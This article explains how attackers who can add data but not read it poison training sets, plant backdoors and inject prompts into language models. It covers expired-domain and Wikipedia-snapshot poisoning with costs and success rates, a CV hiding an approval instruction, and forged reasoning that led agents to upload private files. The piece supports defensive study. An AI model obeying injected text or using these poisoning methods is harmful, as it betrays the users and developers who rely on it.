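# Write-without-read attacks on machine-learning systems: how adding data enables prompt injection, poisoning and backdoors

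## What does it mean to write to a system without being able to read it?

A write-without-read attacker can add data to what a machine-learning system learns from or works on, but cannot see the data already there, the operators' instructions, or the model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Large language models, which produce text, are especially exposed because their developers gather training text from the open web, and users give the trained models pages, emails and files that strangers wrote.

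A stranger leaves a comment under a recipe. Months later, a company copies the page, along with many others, and trains a model on the copies. The stranger has never seen the company's data and may not know it exists, yet the comment has had a small effect on the model's weights. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as the passive route, in which an attacker puts poisoned data on the web and waits for someone to collect it. On the active route, the attacker sends corrupted samples directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles. A contribution channel is any path by which an outsider's data enters training or a model's working text.

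### Reading, writing and two kinds of harm

Computer security has treated reading and writing as separate permissions since the early 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the American research organisation MITRE, built a mathematical model of a computer holding classified files. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, describes the model's two basic kinds of access as observation, which extracts information from a file, and alteration, which inserts information into it. These combine into four permissions: "read" allows only observation, "write" allows both, "execute" allows neither, and "append" allows alteration without observation.

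A stranger with append access can add data to a system but can't read what it holds. This is an ordinary arrangement, and a letterbox works the same way. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) reproduces a design in which every program can add entries to the audit trail but only system managers can read them.

Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised reading, and integrity is protection against unauthorised change. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality stops an employee from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity stops the employee from raising their own. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) has a broader definition that suits AI better, under which a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever the merits of that code. By this definition, the recipe comment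 damages integrity if it makes the model act against its developer's intentions, even though nobody has broken into anything.

The Bell–LaPadula rules protect confidentiality. Each program and each file carries a level, and information may flow only upward. Write λ(s) for the level of a program s and λ(o) for the level of a file o. Then:

- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), so no program reads above its level;
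- s may write to o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o), so no program writes below its level.

The second rule guards against Trojan horses, which are useful programs with a hidden function. Sandhu's example is a text editor that secretly copies its user's private file into another file that the editor's author can open. If the editor runs at the high level, the second rule stops it from making a low-level copy. The rule doesn't apply to people, because the model assumes that a cleared person won't leak information, but it doesn't assume the same of the software that person runs.

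Biba reversed both inequalities. If ω denotes integrity level, a subject s may read an object o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o) and may write to o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o). Information then flows only downward, from more trusted to less trusted places.

Suppose there are two levels, High for the company's training store and Low for the public comments page, and a program runs at each level. The two sets of rules permit the following.

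| Program | File | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (stranger's) | Low (comments page) | read and write | read and write |
| Low (stranger's) | High (training store) | write only | read only |
| High (company's) | Low (comments page) | read only | write only |
| High (company's) | High (training store) | read and write | read and write |

The two models disagree on the second row. Bell–LaPadula lets the stranger write to a store they may not read, because no secret information flows back down. Sandhu calls this a "curious aspect" of the rule and notes that it lets a program with no clearance damage secret data. Some systems therefore let programs write only at their own level. Biba forbids writing to a higher level. A designer who wants to protect both secrecy and integrity needs two labels for every file, because using a single label for both leaves only the first and last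 rows, with no flow between levels.

Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's work, gives the reason the two properties come apart. A program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad data without having read anything. (An attacker who only writes may still get secrets out in the end, by steering some other program that can read them.)

Biba's other rule, against reading downward, matters even more for AI. In the recipe case, the stranger writes to the comments page, not to the training store. That page is Low, and both models allow the write. The breach comes later, in the third row, when the company's High program reads the page and carries its contents upward. MITRE classes such harm as indirect sabotage and compares it to "poison covertly placed in food". A developer who obeyed the rule would train only on sources as trustworthy as the finished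 model should be, which rules out most of the web.

Biba saw that the strict policy would put much useful data out of reach, and described a looser one called the low-water mark. Under it, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. A model that had learned from the comments page would therefore become Low and could not write to anything High. A developer who trains a model on the open web and still treats it as High follows neither policy.

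### One comment, several ways in

The pipeline that produces and runs a language model has several stages, and the same hostile text does different work at each.

It begins with data collection. Programs called crawlers fetch text from web pages in bulk, and the developer adds licensed material, code and records of how people have used earlier models. Filters discard some of this data. At this point the stranger's comment is a line in a file and has not yet affected the model.

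Pretraining comes next, the first and largest stage of training. The model sees part of a text and predicts the rest, and training adjusts its weights to improve the prediction. Repeating this over the whole collection teaches the model general patterns of language and fact. At this stage the comment can become data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

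Lu and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse overall, while a targeted attack makes it wrong about one chosen case. A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In their setting, image classification, the trigger is a visual pattern and the payload is a wrong label. For a language model, the trigger might be an unusual phrase and the payload a piece of faulty code.

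In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that a backdoor's trigger must be rare in ordinary use, because a backdoor that activated often would degrade the model's normal performance and alert its users. They also observe that an attacker normally has to write twice, once to plant the backdoor during training and again to put the trigger into the model's input. With language models, the attacker can avoid the second step by choosing a phrase that the intended victims will type anyway.

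Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions such as running commands or sending messages). The developer trains it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and scored tasks. Poisoning and backdoors are possible here too, but through different channels. A user's rating or a submitted conversation might reach this stage directly, though a recipe comment is unlikely to.

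After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model still receives data from outsiders. In retrieval, a search program looks through a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this changes the information available to the model without retraining it. An attacker who can add one document to the store therefore has a way to reach the model without a training run.

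The last stage is use, when the model receives its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces an answer. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the application designer's instructions, and continues with the user's request, any retrieved documents and the results of any tools. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. The attacker can type the text as a user, which is direct prompt injection, or place instructions in outside content that the model reads while working for someone else, which is indirect prompt injection. The stranger's comment could be an indirect injection on the day it was posted, if it contained an instruction and a reader asked an assistant to summarise the recipe. The attack can work because a language model does not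 firmly separate the instructions it should follow from the other text it reads.

### The attacker, stated exactly

Let D be the data the developer would have used anyway, and let P be the attacker's contribution, a set of at most n items. In the training case the developer fits the weights w to both together, by minimising a loss L that measures the model's errors:

w* = the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

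Lu and colleagues use this formulation for an attacker who injects samples. They distinguish this attacker from a stronger one who changes the entries of D, which they regard as less realistic because it requires breaking into the developer's database. They measure the attacker's budget as ε, the size of P divided by the size of D. The poison rate is the size of P divided by the size of the whole set, so it equals ε/(1 + ε) when both count the same units. For tiny budgets the two are almost identical. If the attacker added as many items as the clean data contains, ε would be 100 per cent and the poison rate 50 per cent.

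In the case of use, the weights are already fixed. The model receives the instructions I, the legitimate data D (now the user's request and documents, not a training set) and P in a single context, and produces an output:

y = f(w, I, D, P)

In both cases the attack succeeds if the model does what the attacker wanted, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt may be one question put to a poisoned model or one whole task given to an agent.

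The write-without-read condition adds a limit on what P can depend on. The attacker can't see the data D, the weights w or the instructions I, so they have to choose P using other knowledge, and P has to work for values of D, w and I that they can only guess at.

Much of the poisoning literature assumes that the attacker knows more. Lu and colleagues list three levels of knowledge that earlier work on indiscriminate attacks had assumed. At the highest, the attacker has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. At the middle level, the attacker has all of these except the test data. At the lowest, the attacker has only the training data, D, which is still more than the stranger with the comment can read. Lu and colleagues built their own attack for the middle level, where the attacker can calculate how each change to P would move the weights. They reported that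 existing attacks from the lowest level were weak and often failed against deep neural networks. That result concerns attempts to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack has a much narrower goal, so the result does not show that blind attackers fail in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that an attacker who cannot see the training set would succeed as often as one who can.

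### How blind is blind?

Vassilev and colleagues separate what an attacker can do from what the attacker knows, and they use the standard terms for knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Black-box is too coarse a category here because it covers both an attacker who can query the model repeatedly and one who never sees its output, so it is worth separating three degrees of read access.

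In the first case, the stranger who posts the comment gets no feedback. They never learn whether anyone collected it, whether a filter removed it, or what the model did.

At the second level, the attacker still gets nothing back from the target but can read public material such as the developer's documentation, descriptions of well-known data sets, the names of the tools an agent can call, and the source code of an open framework that a product runs on. This borders on gray-box knowledge, because public documents may reveal a model's general design or the kind of data it was trained on.

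At the third degree, the attacker can query the finished model as any customer can. It is debatable whether this still counts as writing without reading. In Rushby's terms, observation means extracting information, and a model's answers carry some information about its weights and, through them, about its training data. But the customer sees only the effects of the stored data and cannot open the data, the weights or the instructions. The feedback's usefulness also depends on when the attacker adds the data. Someone who plants text in a web page can test the page on their own copy of an assistant and reword the text within minutes. Someone who poisons pretraining data has to wait for the model's release, and by then can revise only what goes into the next model.

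"Write without read" thus describes a capability, and researchers have no single name for it. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) describes objects above a program's current level that the program can only append to, while Sandhu uses "write" to mean write only. In machine learning, Lu and colleagues refer to injecting poisoned samples. Vassilev and colleagues use "training data control" for power over some of the training set and "resource control" for power over the outside material that a model consumes in use. Database engineers use "blind write" for a transaction that stores a value without first reading the old one, but that term concerns the ordering of transactions and has nothing to do with attackers. These labels also give little indication of what an attacker knows. Two papers on data poisoning may study very different attackers, one who holds a copy of the entire training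 set and one who has only a web page.

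## Why is added data more dangerous in AI than in an ordinary database?

The recipe site keeps its comments in a database, and any stranger can add one. The new row normally changes nothing else. The database returns it when a visitor opens the page and handles every other row as before. The case that added data is more dangerous in AI rests on four claims:

1. Added data can change how the system behaves, because it helps to set a model's weights in training and because a model may obey it when it appears in a context.
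2. Developers and users feed strangers' data to AI systems on purpose, so an attacker has no need to break in.
3. Keeping weights and prompts secret does not stop someone who only writes.
4. Learned behaviour leaves no readable line of code for an engineer to inspect or delete.

For years, strangers could also make databases execute added data as commands, so the contrast with AI is imperfect. The way programmers fixed this flaw helps explain what language models lack.

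### How a database keeps text as text

Programs query most databases in SQL, a language with a strict grammar. Suppose the recipe site lets visitors look up comments by author. A careless programmer pastes whatever name the visitor types into a ready-made command:

`SELECT comment FROM comments WHERE author = '[name]'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a quotation mark as part of the name. The database then treats the name as finished and processes whatever follows as more SQL, which might request or delete another table.

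The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT comment FROM comments WHERE author = ?`

The database first parses this command as a comparison between the author column and a single value. The program supplies the name only afterward, so the database treats a quotation mark in the name as another character to compare, and a name full of SQL commands matches no author. Programmers can also "escape" the visitor's text by marking its special characters as ordinary ones. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that such remedies are sufficient because a well-defined parser processes SQL.

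The telephone network once had a similar flaw. It carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to it. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the problem lasted until a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) sum up the history of such flaws as "detection lost and structure won" in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. For example, better detection of malicious queries did not solve SQL injection.

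### A model reads one sequence

Applications build prompts by pasting text together in the same way. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and F is the model. In its example, p asks an agent to fix the problems in a bug report and d is the report. The person who files the report can include instructions in it.

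Language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query, because they never finish parsing p and so cannot accept d as just a value. English also has no grammar that separates commands from data. "Send the file to Anna" is an order in one email and part of an anecdote in another, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

How badly a model confuses the two is measurable. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, take a task s, some data d and a short extra instruction x, and compare the model's output when x sits among the instructions with its output when x sits in the data:

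separation = the average difference between g(s + x, d) and g(s, x + d)

Here g(instructions, data) is the model's output. If a model only joins its two inputs, both cases produce the same string, s + x + d, and the score is zero.

In one harmless test, a model is asked to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage includes a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has treated the data as an instruction. The practical score is how often a model ignores such a question in the data, counting only cases where it answers the same question when it is among the instructions. GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent, so it answered the stray question in about four out of five of those cases. A better-worded prompt raised its score to 95.3 per cent. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) raised the average for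 seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but these models then answered only 50 per cent of the questions placed among their instructions, down from 67.8 per cent.

These models are old, and the test contains no attacks. But even at its best, GPT-4 followed instructions in the data hundreds of times, whereas a correct parameterised query never runs a visitor's text as a command.

Developers also tag each part of the context with its source, such as the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally attribute text to the source given in its tag. They built probes, which are small classifiers that estimate this attribution from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical web text in different tags so that the probes could not rely on writing style.

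They then ran the probes in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, on a conversation about gardening. The probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85 per cent probability of being the model's own reasoning with correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text affected the result more than its tags did. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

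There is also a mathematical argument that training cannot remove the problem completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers that stand for text) and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

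½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best observer misidentifies the source 5 per cent of the time. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because the word "send" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the surrounding text has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Under their assumptions, the result rules out a guarantee of perfect protection, but it does not show how low the failure rate could go. It also does not cover designs that enforce a separation, such as a rule-checker outside the model or the separate representation of data that *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

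### The confused deputy

How much harm an instruction can do depends on what the program obeying it is allowed to do. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and customers could name a file to receive debugging output.

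One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The customer needed only the name, because the operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the customer's. The compiler wrote over the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" because it had one authority from Tymshare and another from the customer, with no way to indicate which it was using. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses its own capability for the statistics. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

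In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C applies the idea to language models. In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model follows that instruction, it uses the recruiter's authority to serve the candidate, much as the compiler used Tymshare's authority to serve a customer.

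David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the compiler was fixable but that language models are "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler opened files in separate steps, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model only predicts the next token from everything before it, so it has no internal step where a programmer could attach the candidate's authority to the candidate's words. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should limit what a confused model can do.

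Schneier, like Narisetty and colleagues, places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, while David C calls the comparison dangerous. They all attribute both attacks to data and commands sharing a channel. But David C worries that engineers who remember how SQL injection was fixed will expect a similar fix for prompt injection. Website developers widely adopted the SQL fix only after a decade of breaches, even though it already existed.

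### What training does with added data

In training, a stranger's text need not contain an instruction at all. *Wild Patterns* (2017) gives the usual mathematical form of poisoning, an optimisation problem with another inside it. In the notation used so far, with D for the developer's data and P for the attacker's:

- outer problem: choose P to minimise A(w*)
- inner problem: w* = the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

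The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. The attacker can lower A only by choosing P. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), the poison should make the developer's efforts to reduce L also reduce A.

A model with a single weight, w, shows how this works. Let D be 99 numbers with an average of 0, and let training choose the w with the smallest total squared distance from the data, which is the data's average. The attacker wants w to equal 1, so A is (w − 1)², and may add one number, p. Training then gives w* = p/100, so adding 100 makes w* equal 1. But a write-without-read attacker doesn't know how many numbers D contains, and if it had 999 with the same average, the same p would move w only to 0.1.

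An ordinary database could also compute this average, and one absurd entry would distort it just as much. But the operator could delete that row and recalculate instantly.

For a neural network, the outer problem is very hard because judging any one P exactly would take a complete training run. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that alternates between training a model on the poisoned data and adjusting the poison. Because of the computation required, attackers often use approximate methods, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains one that uses gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. The attacker designs poison whose gradient matches the gradient of their own goal, so ordinary training moves the model toward that goal.

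These methods need a copy of the model or a good substitute, which an attacker who can only post comments may not have. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the target, including its defences.

Unlike in the averaging example, the effect also does not grow in proportion to the amount of poison. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was to answer Michael in German but respond normally to control prompts. Fine-tuning the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced this behaviour at most 4 per cent of the time. The model learned it only when the training set also contained clean examples, but too much clean data weakened the effect when there were few poisoned examples. A blind attacker does not control the amount of clean data or the mixture.

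### Open doors and locked weights

AI systems and the recipe site both invite data from strangers, but they use it differently. The site displays a comment, whereas an AI developer uses it to set a model's weights, and an assistant reads it while deciding what to do next.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker with no access to a developer's training code, data or weights. This attacker posts through public comment forms, as any visitor can, and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. The researchers assume the attacker can test comments on publicly released filtering tools, so this is a blind attacker who can read public material.

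Protecting a model's weights from theft would not stop such an attacker, because a company could do that perfectly and still have trained the weights on hostile data. Dave Banerjee, who writes for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, argues that AI security has concentrated on theft. He notes that the research organisation RAND has produced a detailed framework for protecting the confidentiality of model weights, but nobody has produced an equivalent for integrity. The Bell–LaPadula rules also leave integrity unprotected, because they permit writing upward.

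Secrecy makes the attacker's work harder. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the main difficulty in prompt injection as writing the malicious text, often without knowing the developer's system prompt. But attacks can still succeed. Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning in a web page that agents had to summarise, and the agents uploaded a private file in 56 to 70 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The researchers had no access to the models' weights and did not revise the text after a failure, though they used samples of how the models phrase their reasoning.

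Secrecy and access control help most in post-training. Banerjee points out that much post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to alter it. In his fictional scenario of a state attack, spies break into a company to study its data filters before flooding public code repositories with poisoned data. They could attack without studying the filters, but doing so lets them learn what will get through.

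### Nothing to delete

When programmers find a malicious line in ordinary software, they can read it, work out what it does and remove it, but a model's weights contain no such line. Reading the training data may not help much either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined code from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty material to crawlers, and found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of the samples. Yet 93.6 per cent passed a public filtering process for training code, against 95 per cent of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub, because the filters checked the code's form but not whether it was correct.

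Some harmful data contains no errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that quality filters removed many openly harmful examples. Other examples looked innocent but weakened a model's safety training. Their quality scores overlapped with those of normal data, so filtering them out would also have removed much good data.

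A developer who finds the poison after training can remove its effects by retraining without it, but must pay for the training again. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen examples more cheaply. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight such methods the complete list of poisoned samples, and none could undo every type of attack tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", stresses that poisoning is meant to induce a behaviour, not to make the model memorise a text. A model may therefore keep the behaviour even when it can no longer repeat the poisoned examples.

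Developers rarely have a complete list of the poisoned samples, and without one even retraining can fail. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the undetected samples put the trigger back into the new model. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers altered 1 per cent of a training set, and retraining without 80 per cent of the altered samples did not remove the damage. One unlearning method did remove a well-known kind of backdoor with only 10 per cent of the poisoned samples identified, so removal is possible in principle but unreliable at present.

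This claim about deletion applies mainly to training. An injected instruction in a model's context is ordinary text, so an engineer who finds it can delete it. But it may have spread by then. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), warn that a summary of a conversation can carry the injection along with everything else.

### Write-only attacks before AI

Attackers who could only write were doing serious damage long before language models. In stored cross-site scripting, the stranger's recipe comment contains program code. The site saves the comment and sends it with the page, and every later visitor's browser runs the code with that visitor's access to the site. The attacker doesn't need to see the database or know who will visit. But like SQL injection, this flaw has a structural remedy. The site encodes comments so that browsers display any code in them as text, and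 restricts which sources browsers may run code from.

Spam and search manipulation are harder to set aside. They have no such remedy, because no rule of syntax distinguishes an honest recommendation from a paid one. Graf and colleagues liken their attacker to a propagandist, or to the operator of a social botnet who runs many accounts through a site's public interface. So AI is not unique in lacking a clean separation between good and hostile input.

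Most added data has no noticeable effect on a model. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant a comment would get it into a finished training set. They also trained small models on poisoned data that favoured one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean assistant data. About 40 per cent of the bias survived in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15 per cent in one with 709 million. Banerjee calls pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" tactic and finds no case in which it gave a model a meaningful, systematic ideological bias.

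These figures are a good reason not to worry about the average comment. They offer less reassurance about an attacker who can post automatically on a very large number of pages, particularly because a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

Added data is more dangerous in AI because an attack can both do serious harm and be hard to prevent. Cross-site scripting can give an attacker wide powers, but web developers know how to prevent it. Search manipulation has no complete cure, but it mostly moves a page up a list that a person then reads and judges. An AI agent has both problems, because no parser separates its instructions from its data and it may be able to send emails, run commands or make payments. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. With poisoned training data, one successful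 attack also affects every user of the finished model, and the effect persists after the site's owner has deleted the poisoned comment.

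## Where can outsiders add data, and how much of it reaches training?

An outsider can get data into a training set by taking over a web page, editing or commenting on someone else's page, rating a chatbot's answers, or writing training examples for pay. Researchers have measured the web routes most closely, mostly through simulations and passive observation because a real attack would harm whoever used the data. They have also trained small models on poisoned ratings. The evidence on paid contractors is thinner and consists of news reports of poor controls at one large supplier and experiments with altered labels.

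### Buying web pages that a dataset already lists

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could get data into the training set. They began with large collections of captioned images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites.

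Some of those sites have since closed. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and decide what each listed address returns. A developer who downloads the images later then gets different ones from those the list's compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker needs to read only the public list and doesn't need to know who will download the images or when. But the captions are fixed, so an attacker who wants a model to mistake something for an apple has to buy domains that hosted images whose captions already mention apples.

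Controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) would have cost roughly $60 a year at 2023 prices. An attack can succeed with far fewer images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets in their own copy of the dataset, then trained an image model on the result. The model gave six of the ten target images the intended wrong label. In a second test, nine out of ten harmless images set off a filter for unsafe content.

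To find out whether anyone still downloaded such collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered the requests only with an error message. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already tried the attack and found none.

The $60 figure is out of date, because six datasets have since published a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the image changes, so anyone downloading the images can reject replacements. But checking is optional, and it discards a lot of good data. In one 2018 collection, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, because website owners resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons.

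### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia, published at regular intervals, rather than the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but each copy keeps the text an article had when it was copied, even if a volunteer corrected the article soon afterward.

Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict that moment. Copying of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the programs doing it worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An article that came up five hours into one run would come up about five hours into the next:

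expected time = start of this run + (article's time in the last run − start of the last run)

Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. The attacker then has to edit the article before the program copies it, but late enough that volunteers don't correct it first. About 32 per cent of the volunteers' corrections took more than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

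The researchers worked from Wikipedia's public record of past changes and made no edits themselves, so the percentages measure how often the timing would work. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to vandalise articles on that scale.

### How many planted comments would survive?

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which many developers rely. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published an analysis called HALFLIFE, which estimates how likely a stranger's comment on an ordinary web page is to get through the whole process. It multiplies three probabilities:

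P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to what passed the stage before it. To estimate the first probability, the researchers searched 181,857 archived pages for signs of a comment system and found one on 3.4 per cent.

The second stage of the study replaced the comments on archived web pages with questions and answers averaging about 37 words, without posting anything on real websites. A standard program then reduced each page to plain text, discarding menus and other clutter. The planted comment remained in 71.9 per cent of cases.

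The third stage used Dolma 3's own filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, a filter for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a program that scores writing quality passed 47.1 per cent of what remained. Together that makes 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 0.055. The complete estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

To get n documents into the training set, an attacker must try a number of pages equal to n divided by this probability. In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, and getting that many into the training set would take about 190,000 pages.

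That total overstates the work involved, because almost 97 per cent of those pages have nowhere to leave a comment and a program can skip them. The attacker would post about 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300, comments.

In another respect, the estimate is too favourable to the attacker, because the 3.4 per cent includes every page with a comment system, whether or not a stranger can use it. In a larger count by the same researchers, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker used only those pages, and they survived filtering equally well, the number of pages to search would grow to a little over 800,000. Spam filters and human moderators would also remove some comments, and archived pages don't show how many. However, Graf and colleagues posted automatically to their own test site, which ran the popular publishing software WordPress with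 its default settings, and every method they tried worked without an account.

A comment's wording seems to have little effect on whether its page passes the filters, because they assess the page as a whole and a few dozen words seldom change the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, against 5.5 per cent with planted ones, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it after each which versions had survived. The survival rate did not improve significantly, so an attacker who can test comments on public filtering tools may have little advantage over one who can't.

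The choice of filters matters much more, and HALFLIFE tested only one set. Zhang and colleagues ran a sample of ordinary Common Crawl pages through their reconstructions of three other public pipelines. About 0.2 per cent of the pages passed DCLM's filters, 8.7 per cent passed FineWeb's and 15.3 per cent passed C4's. If a comment is generally kept or dropped along with its page, the number of pages the attacker needs could fall from 190,000 to a third of that or less under C4's rules, or rise about twentyfold under DCLM's.

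The range was wider still for text from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty material to crawlers. DCLM kept 0.1 per cent of it and C4 kept 50.8 per cent. Small formatting details also had large effects. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9 per cent of one set of meaningless generated pages, but only 16.4 per cent of the same pages without punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

Such simulations can be checked against one real case. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless supply of generated pages. Two of the crawls used for the FineWeb dataset had captured 36 pages from a Nepenthes site. Zhang and colleagues searched the part of the released dataset that came from those crawls and found one of the pages. Their reconstruction had kept 3 per cent of the site's archived pages, so they would expect to find about one. However, the site's operator controlled the whole page, and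 nobody has published a similar check for comments.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Text advertising seems unlikely to reach Common Crawl's archive, although it looks easier than commenting because a buyer can place text on thousands of sites without dealing with their owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty. An advertising network fills a slot only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

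Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most advertising slots filled, but 75.9 per cent of the advertisements sat in separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the surrounding page's text. A few slots did add text to the page itself, but none of it came from advertisers. It was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code. The test covered advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which publishers add deliberately.

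Planted text that gets past the filters can still disappear if the developer uses a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents, but claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 per cent, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

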